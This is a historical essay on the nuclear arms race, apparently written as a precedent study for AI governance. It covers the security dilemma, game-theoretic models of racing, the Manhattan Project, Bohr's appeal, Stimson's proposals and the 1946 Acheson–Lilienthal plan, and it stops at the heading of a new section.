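# The Nuclear Arms Race and the Failure of International Control, 1939–1972: A Case Study in Racing

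## Atomic bombs, arms races and the security dilemma

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build atomic bombs, later hydrogen bombs, and the aircraft and missiles to deliver them. Scientists in Britain and the United States began the work during the Second World War, partly because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1945 American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Five months later the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to negotiate "international control", which then meant regulating atomic weapons and the industry behind them by treaty or through an international body. The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan to the commission in June 1946. The talks failed, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two countries went on to build arsenals that together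 held tens of thousands of warheads. They first agreed to limit some of these forces in 1972.

An arms race is competitive arming in which each side arms at least partly in response to what the other does or is expected to do. Two governments may start one because each fears the other, because their goals conflict, or because generals, manufacturers and voters at home reward arming. How much each cause contributed to the nuclear arms race matters beyond Cold War history, because writers on artificial intelligence now look to the episode for precedents, as Zaidi and Dafoe did in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

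### Fissile material and the plants that make it

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With enough of the right material packed closely together, this chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate and draws off the heat, while a bomb releases the energy all at once.

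The material a bomb needs, called fissile material, is in practice either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. According to *Fissile Material Basics*, by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American research group, plutonium-239 for practical purposes does not occur in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

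A bomb needs very little plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains a far higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. IEER's *What are fissile materials?* puts the requirement at 15 to 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first bomb, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), advanced programmes can build one with 3.5 kilograms.

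Getting those few kilograms is the hard part. The two kinds of uranium behave alike chemically and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so a plant has to exploit that small difference over and over. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, built its enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), by the spring of 1945 they were typically enriching uranium to 80 to 89 per cent. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) called the Oak Ridge plants "huge and bulky in the extreme" and noted that they used enormous amounts of power. They expected enrichment to keep requiring such plants but warned that no law of nature guaranteed it, and gas centrifuges later did the same job with a small fraction of the electricity.

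Plutonium requires different production facilities. Because it is a separate element, it can be chemically separated from uranium, but spent reactor fuel is so radioactive that operators must do this by remote control behind thick shielding. At Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, the Manhattan Project built a production reactor and, beside it, a chemical separation plant so large that it became known as the Queen Mary (*The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, 2021). Plutonium also required a different bomb design. The Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together. In 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos therefore turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core.

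Almost all of this plant also has civilian uses. An enrichment works that makes reactor fuel can, in theory, keep enriching the uranium to bomb grade. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) notes that one broad type, the thermal-neutron reactor, has produced most of the world's nuclear electricity and most of its weapon plutonium. Fuel left in a reactor longer accumulates more plutonium-240, which makes it worse bomb material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives less than 7 per cent plutonium-240 for weapons-grade plutonium and 19 per cent or more for reactor-grade. But the operator decides when to remove the fuel, and the building looks the same either way. India used a civilian breeder-reactor programme as cover to obtain a reprocessing plant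 that later served its weapons programme.

Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that peaceful and military atomic development were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent", so a promise to pursue only peaceful development would rest on the good faith of whoever made it. It also follows that a country with a large and entirely legal atomic industry has a head start on breakout, which is a rush to build a bomb by a state that leaves or cheats on a control agreement.

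### The security dilemma

The old problem of states having to rely on each other's good faith got its modern name, the security dilemma, in the first years of the atomic age. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears that others will attack or subjugate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the first group's fear. This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw two blocs armed with atomic bombs as its extreme case.

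Robert Jervis (1978) stated the security dilemma in the form most later writers use. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he argued that many of the steps a state takes to become more secure make other states less secure. His example is the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

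Jervis's main addition was to show that the dilemma is much worse at some times than at others, and that two variables explain much of the difference. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, the rival's next answer is smaller still, and the arms race dies down. This variable also matters in a crisis, because if the side that strikes first gains a great deal, even a government that wants peace has reason not to wait.

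The other variable is whether offensive arms look different from defensive ones. Where states can protect themselves with defences that cannot be used to invade, such as forts, peaceful governments can recognise each other by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive arms. Jervis conceded that the distinction is often unclear. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

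The two variables combine to give four situations. When offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive arms look alike, arms races are likely and crises tend to turn into wars. When defence has the advantage and the difference is visible, the security dilemma almost disappears. Between these extremes, a strong defence can make up for arms that look alike, as Jervis thought it had in most periods of history, and visible differences give peaceful states some warning even where attack is easy. In the short run, states act on their beliefs about whether offence or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 European governments were convinced that attack would win quickly, and they mobilised on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

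Before anyone has built a weapon, it is already hard to tell whether a country's atomic industry has a military purpose. Jervis observed that a railway near a frontier alarms the neighbours most when it has no commercial use, because its purpose must then be military. A power reactor always has a commercial use, so an honest government cannot use its reactor to prove that it is honest, because a dishonest government could give the same explanation.

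### Spirals and deterrence

A rival that is arming may be frightened, as the security dilemma suggests, or it may simply be ambitious. In the spiral model, which assumes fear, a government makes a show of strength to induce caution, but the rival takes it as proof of hostile intent. Threats feed mutual fear, and both sides end up worse off. In the deterrence model, which assumes ambition, weakness invites aggression. A government makes concessions to satisfy its rival, and the rival concludes that it can safely demand more. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which build on an earlier book by Jervis, both models trace war to a government that adopts a policy in the false belief that the other side will comply. They differ on whether that policy is making threats or making concessions.

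So a policy that works in one situation does harm in the other. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s. Many in Britain had concluded that avoidable hostility had caused the First World War, and they approached Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair treatment could satisfy. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

The opposite mistake is easy to make because people tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said it had none, and referred any government that complained to the biblical verse about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of aggressive intent. Jervis argued that Acheson's way of reading the evidence could not have shown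 him that Soviet aims were defensive if they were, though Jervis did not claim that they were.

Sources differ somewhat on how much misperception a spiral requires. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and separates these from tragic cases, which arise from real competition for security. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) instead presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. It argues that states that want only security can still compete and sour their relations. The distinction matters because better information about a rival can correct a misperception, but it does little for two governments that already understand each other and still cannot both be safe with the weapons available.

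### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma: an illustrative example

Game theory can show more exactly when fear alone produces a race. In the example below, two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or arm, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs for Truman or Stalin.

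| Own choice | The other restrains | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Arm | 2 in the stag hunt, 4 in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

If arming alone is worth 2, mutual restraint is the best result for both sides. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all of them keep their posts but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains itself. The expected value of restraint is 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and that of arming is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > ½. Below that, even a state that wants nothing from its rival will arm, and the rival, seeing this, has less reason to hold back.

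Jervis listed the things that make cooperation easier, and here they correspond to changes in *p* or the payoffs. Inspection raises *p*. Protection against being cheated raises the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold drops from one half to one third. Carrying out an agreement in small steps has a similar effect, because a betrayal at any one step does little harm.

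If both governments come to believe that a decisive technology would give whoever has it first or alone a lasting power to dictate terms, the payoff for arming alone rises from 2 to 4. The expected payoff from arming is then 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* expected from holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Reassurance no longer works, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still has a reason to arm.

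If one government expects a payoff of 4 from arming and the other knows it, the second can set *p*, the probability that the first will show restraint, at zero. Arming (1) then beats restraint (0) for the second government even if its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt, so both arm. A frightened state and an ambitious one therefore look the same from outside. This is why the choice between the spiral and deterrence models seldom depends on the weapons themselves and often depends on private records of what leaders expected and wanted.

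Restraint is easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each player holds back until the other arms and then arms permanently, and let *q* be the chance that another round follows. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − *q*) and a betrayal is worth 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*), so restraint holds as long as *q* is at least one third. A decisive technology undermines this too, because if the winner of one round can dictate terms permanently, there are no later rounds in which to punish a betrayal.

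### Second-strike capability

Whether the bomb was decisive in this sense depended on whether the victim could retaliate. A state with a second-strike capability has forces that can survive an attack and strike back, so attacking it first means being destroyed in turn. Jervis argued that the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage, although no one can stop the incoming weapons. Both sides can have this protection at once, and neither has to match the other's every purchase to keep it. It was also fairly cheap, as in 1978 he put the American cost of deterring a direct attack at less than one per cent of national product. In the example, the 4 shrinks back, because further arming no longer gives a state the power to dictate. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise write that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike.

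Under these conditions, the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive" are reversed. A submarine missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city is defensive, because it is useful only for retaliation. A system that shields cities is offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Forces that an enemy could destroy on the ground are dangerous to everyone, because their owner must use them early or lose them. Jervis thought the bombers and missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable in this way, and that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this.

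Two states can remain rivals even after both have a second-strike capability. War would be the worst outcome for both, so they are playing what game theorists call chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and has an incentive to look reckless. Some strategists also believed that having more weapons still mattered, either because allies and rivals saw it as a sign of resolve or because a country with more missiles could fight and win a limited nuclear war. Jervis replied that the United States had largely created the first belief itself, since foreign governments took their view of the nuclear balance from the American debate. His reply is plausible but hard to test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, date the loss of much of the American nuclear advantage to the early 1960s, and the United States and the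 Soviet Union both kept seeking an advantage long after that.

### The seven episodes

The race up to 1972 falls into seven episodes, some of which overlap. In the table, "stages" means the order in which states would disclose information, accept inspection, hand over plants and give up bombs.

| Years | Episode | What restraint would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1945 | The race against Germany and the decision not to tell the Soviet Union | Secrecy towards a wartime ally |
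| March 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal plan | National ownership of uranium mines and dangerous plants |
| 1946–1949 | The Baruch and Gromyko plans at the UNAEC | Atomic weapons and plants, with the stages in dispute |
| 1945–1949 | The American and Soviet bomb programmes during the talks | Production of fissile material and bombs |
| 1949–1955 | The decision to build the hydrogen bomb | Development and testing of a far more powerful weapon |
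| 1954–1961 | The bomber gap and the missile gap | Long-range bombers and missiles |
| 1967–1972 | Missile defence, multiple warheads and the first limits | Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which try to shoot down incoming warheads, and MIRVs, several separately aimed warheads on one missile |

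## The race against Germany and the decision not to tell the Soviet Union, 1939–1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years, though he did not yet know of an element that would sustain one. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium with neutrons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), the announcement of their discovery itself prompted fears of a German bomb. In August 1939 Szilard told President Roosevelt in *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939) that nobody could have attacked the problem with reasonable hope before that year, but that recent experiments pointed to a workable chain reaction.

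He knew much less about Germany. A letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard had helped to draft and Albert Einstein signed, mentioned two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. The evidence was thin, but the suspicion was correct to the extent that a German research effort did begin that autumn.

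Roosevelt first responded by setting up a small committee. American work sped up only in 1941. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives much of the credit to the British, who had studied whether a bomb was feasible and become convinced that it might matter in the war. In September 1941 James Conant, a chemist who helped run American war research, said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward*, 2014). Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October and a full production programme in mid-1942.

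Many of the scientists saw the bomb as a deterrent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, persuaded himself that only the threat of retaliation in kind would stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. Rotblat (1985) recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* that he never imagined the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

### The German project and the Alsos mission

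By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, using either separated uranium or plutonium. He also thought it would take many years, which put it beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies', according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to him. The project lost its priority and passed to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, Hitler's new armaments minister, a meeting that *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats as confirming a decision already made. Heisenberg asked for modest funds and got them, while Wernher von Braun's rockets got priority. The project continued as research towards a small reactor using natural uranium and heavy water.

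Whether the German physicists wanted to fail is disputed. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, said they had quietly agreed to play down the bomb so that nobody would order them to build it. Heisenberg's reaction to Hiroshima in August 1945 is some evidence against this. The British were holding him at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and he at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. This would be odd if he had been hiding a workable design, although he may have found the industrial effort incredible. Speer had been told that no bomb would arrive in time to affect the war, which explains the German decision without a conspiracy.

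American officials did not know any of this. They knew that Germany had begun uranium research early and had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it, according to HistoryNet. In August 1943 the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project warned that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long, according to Arjun Makhijani of IEER. As late as February 1944, Szilard wrote in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* that the United States had "presumably lost" the lead in knowledge it had held in 1939.

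British scientists may have discovered as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. FAS gave that date and added that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. The Americans may have been doubtful because few signs of a bomb project could mean either that there was no project or that the Germans were hiding it well.

The Alsos mission, a unit of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe and seized papers, equipment and people, settled the question. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, it reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several nuclear scientists at the university. From the papers they had left, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear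 Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

### Why the American project went on

Rotblat asked to leave once he learned that the German project was dead, and he left before Christmas 1944. The authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Four decades later, he recalled his shock that March when General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) cautioned that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the familiar story of a resignation on principle, and noted that the story apparently became public only with Rotblat's own article. Still, Rotblat is the only scientist usually named as having left because the German threat had gone.

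By then the project had other purposes. In 1943 planners had discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a target. In April 1945 Groves reported that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). "Always" was an overstatement, since Groves later said that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany. In the same report, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves also wrote that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

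Fear of Germany explains why the project began and why it was so hurried, but not why it continued during the nine months between Strasbourg and Hiroshima. In those months the Americans were working to end the war with Japan, and some of them were also thinking about the Soviet Union.

### Belfield's argument and the replies to it

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) argued that the wartime scientists had no rival in the race to build a bomb. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, so the main effect of the American sprint was to bring nuclear weapons into the world early, perhaps by a decade. Annual spending peaked at 0.4 per cent of national output, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield discussed Szilard alongside Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who believed in the later "missile gap", as a warning to people working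 on AI, who might one day join a sprint when their rival is not in one. He also suggested that international control might have had a much better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953.

That suggestion is the weakest part of the argument. The discovery of fission was public, and physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union understood what it implied. If the bomb had been delayed into the 1950s, two secret Cold War programmes might have developed it in parallel, which would hardly have been a more promising start for control.

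One reader of Belfield's essay objected that its argument relies on hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, or the possibility that a murderous regime would have a monopoly on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a German monopoly would have been a hundred times as bad as spending the money on the project, and that the project would have prevented that harm. Then any chance of a German bomb above one in a hundred was enough to justify going ahead. Belfield could answer that the project did more harm than the money spent, because it also brought the weapon to other countries sooner. Including that harm raises the threshold, but probably not above the odds that a sensible person would have given in 1941.

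Belfield conceded that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time. He argued more narrowly that accurate intelligence in 1942 or 1943 would have been very valuable, and that when it did arrive, it did not stop the build-up. Both claims are sound, but the second is more troubling. The same reasoning that justified starting in 1941 removed the original justification at the end of 1944, yet almost nobody went back over it.

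Another reader complained about the choice of cases, since governments also underestimate their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield accepted that he had shown only that mistaken races happen, not that they are the usual kind.

### Bohr's appeal and the Hyde Park agreement

While the Americans overestimated the Germans, they and the British were keeping the project secret from their Soviet ally. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without mutual consent. Churchill was already thinking about the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he warned that "Germany or Russia" might win the race and use the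 weapon for blackmail.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark that autumn, learned of the project in Britain, and decided that the secrecy was a mistake. He wanted the Western governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it and to open talks on control while they were still allies, because he thought waiting would deepen suspicion. In a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he wrote that without an agreement a permanent danger might outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great".

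Bohr was vague about how control would work. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the memorandum gave no specifics about inspection, existing weapons or raw materials. He relied largely on openness, because if scientists everywhere talked freely, their sudden silence in one country would reveal a secret project. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, found this too optimistic: "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism." A state can run a shadow programme, and its scientists can lie to their friends abroad. The criticism applies less to a memorandum from March 1945, in which Bohr proposed opening every major industrial and military enterprise to international control. That would have provided a real check, but Stalin would have had to concede far more.

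Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944 for about half an hour. *the thinkability of nuclear weapons* (johnw) retells the account of Bohr's son Aage, who said that Churchill lectured the two of them like schoolboys. Roosevelt gave Bohr an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed taken with his ideas. Three weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill rejected them. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they refused to tell the world about the bomb as a step towards international control, agreed to continue Anglo-American collaboration after the war, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

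### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to his advisers. On 22 September he called in Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, and talked about sharing everything with Britain after the war. Bush thought that a close partnership with Britain alone could damage relations with Russia. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that he could not say so because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room. It also shows that Bush thought Bohr favoured British and American control of the bomb after the war. Bohr wanted nearly the opposite, and Bush's own views were much closer to Bohr's than he realised.

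On 30 September Bush and Conant put those views to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They expected other countries could catch up within three or four years and that hydrogen bombs might follow, so trying to keep the monopoly would push the Soviets into a secret effort of their own. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information, but not of manufacturing or military details, under an international body whose inspectors could enter laboratories, factories and military sites in every country. Their timing was about right, as the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

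Roosevelt chose secrecy without fully weighing it against openness. He heard Bohr, but he never received the most fully developed case for approaching the Soviet Union, and he settled the policy with Churchill before his own experts had been consulted. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, inherited the secrecy without knowing that the Hyde Park agreement existed.

### The Franck Report and Potsdam

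On 25 April 1945, Stimson warned Truman that the American monopoly on the bomb could not last (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May to advise on the bomb, could not agree on how long the monopoly would last or what to do with it. Groves estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable.

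Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory criticized this reasoning in the Franck Report of 11 June 1945. The refugee physicist James Franck chaired their committee, and Szilard was a member. The report argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium ore could protect the United States for more than a few years. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that any agreement would need, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible and a race was coming, the report argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead before other countries began in earnest. This argument was shrewd, but it assumed that they had not already begun.

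The Interim Committee kept to its plan of using the bomb on Japan without warning, but at the urging of J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, it recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the weapon beforehand and perhaps propose later talks. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records the wording Stimson suggested. If the Potsdam conference with Stalin went well, Truman might say that work on the bomb was progressing well, that an attempt to use it would come soon, and that success would call for discussions on how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for details, Truman could decline to give them.

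Truman said much less than this. On 24 July, eight days after the first test, he walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not use the word "atomic" or propose any talks. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Stimson himself had become less enthusiastic about the idea during the conference because he had come to doubt that any control scheme could work with a police state.

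### Stimson's memorandum of 11 September 1945

Within two months Stimson had changed his mind again. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he argued that the United States could not use the bomb to force political change in Russia, and that trying would make agreement less likely. If Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he warned, the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He cared less about whether Moscow got the bomb in four years or twenty than about whether it was a willing partner when it did.

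He proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, go directly to the Soviets and offer to stop improving and making bombs if they and the British did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that all three governments agreed never to use one without the others' consent. He wanted to keep smaller countries out at first because he thought Moscow would not take a general conference seriously. He admitted that the proposal was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might lead to a Soviet bomb a little sooner.

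Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and split. Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported it, and Navy Secretary James Forrestal opposed it. Truman took the question to the United Nations, the kind of forum Stimson had advised against, instead of making the direct offer.

### What an early approach could have changed

Roosevelt and Truman kept the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union, but Soviet intelligence had known of it since 1942, and from 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov directed a Soviet project. Colleagues admired Kurchatov's scientific intuition, but David Holloway, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), used Kurchatov's own memoranda to show that it owed much to detailed reports on American work. One report, based on information from Klaus Fuchs, described the plutonium bomb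 tested in July 1945, and Kurchatov's team based the first Soviet bomb on it. Fuchs was a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. Churchill and Roosevelt had worried instead that Niels Bohr would leak information to the Soviets.

Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have given away very little. But the silence gave him evidence about his allies' intentions, since he could see that they were building the bomb and hiding it from him. Telling him in 1944 or early 1945 would have removed that grievance. It was also the best time for a bargain, because Stalin ordered his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and a government finds it easier to forgo a programme before it has committed resources to it.

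It is much harder to believe that an early approach would have prevented a Soviet bomb. Stalin had started his project while the Americans were still his allies, and telling him about theirs would not have made a bomb less valuable to him. Bush and Conant's scheme also needed foreign inspectors inside Soviet military plants, which Stalin was very unlikely to accept. Stimson's freeze was easier to accept, but it included no inspection, so Truman would have had no good way to tell whether the Soviets were complying. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the later talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including conflicts of interest around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. An approach before Hiroshima might have reduced the mistrust with little downside, but it would have left most of the conflicts unresolved.

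## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership, March 1946

James Byrnes, by now Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 still expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference made little progress. Byrnes came home inclined to put off atomic negotiations. But the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, were due in Washington in mid-November, so on 3 November Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush for a policy.

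Bush proposed three stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. They would then exchange practical information, including industrial methods, while setting up an international inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use. Zaidi and Dafoe identify this as the first proposal to emphasise stages, which would let each side test the other's good faith before risking more. Like Stimson, Bush wanted to bring in the Soviets, but he wanted to do it through the United Nations.

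Byrnes liked the plan but asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively answered that the country would go on making fissile material. Once the talks had gone far enough, it would announce that it was storing the material as bars instead of assembling it into bombs. When an inspection system was working, it would invite the inspectors to look. Since the bars could still be made into bombs, the gesture would only have delayed assembly.

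Truman, Attlee and King adopted the substance of Bush's plan on 15 November. For the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow that December, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky redrafted it with one important change, which allowed work on a stage to begin before the previous one was complete. This was politically risky at home, where polls that autumn had found some 70 per cent of the public against sharing atomic secrets. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of Congress repeatedly made Truman promise to release nothing before safeguards were in place. The proposal that came out of Moscow restored the strict order of stages. Time's *International Safety in a Package* summarised it as four stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began.

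The Soviets put atomic energy last on the Moscow agenda and surprised Byrnes by accepting most of the proposal, but they insisted that the new United Nations commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows Byrnes agreeing to this on 23 December. The General Assembly created the UNAEC a month later and asked it, among other things, for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", though the US government did not yet know what the other means might be.

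### Acheson's committee and its consultants

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to work that out. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They handed the detailed work to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The other consultants were Oppenheimer, the only physicist, and three executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

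He influenced the result more than anyone else. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the board followed his lead in putting an international authority at the centre of the plan, and a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, credits him with the idea of controlling uranium at the mine. The five men worked on little else for more than seven weeks, touring Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioning scientists and geologists. They had expected only to list alternatives and their weaknesses, but they ended with a unanimous recommendation. Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes on 17 March, and the State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

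### Why inspection alone would not work

The consultants started, as most people did, with a treaty that outlawed the bomb, left each country to run its own atomic industry and sent inspectors to check. They rejected it partly on technical grounds. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every step from ore to weapon along every possible route. One diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would also have to know as much as the people they were watching because, as Barnard and colleagues put it, nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose principle he has never heard of.

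The human difficulties of inspection seemed worse to the board. Able scientists would not want careers in auditing and policing. Inspectors would have to keep track of individual scientists, probably including students, and would see industrial secrets. The board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Each inspection would also openly call a nation's good faith into question.

The underlying problem was rivalry. A government that suspected its neighbour of misusing a legal plant would have a strong reason to start a secret programme, even if the suspicion was false. The board had described the security dilemma four years before Herz named it, and had concluded that no amount of policing would solve it as long as states owned the plants.

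The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed changing what counted as a violation. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what the uranium was for. The plan would instead bar states from mining uranium at all, so any mine a state opened would be a "red light" whatever its stated purpose. It would also bar states from owning reactors that make plutonium, so no one would have to prove that a state's reactor was for peaceful use.

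Somebody would still have to look for hidden mines and plants. The board argued that this search would be manageable because a bomb programme needed so many large and unusual installations that a state could not hide them all. That was a reasonable judgement about the plants of 1946, but it became less reliable once centrifuges replaced them.

### Dangerous and safe activities

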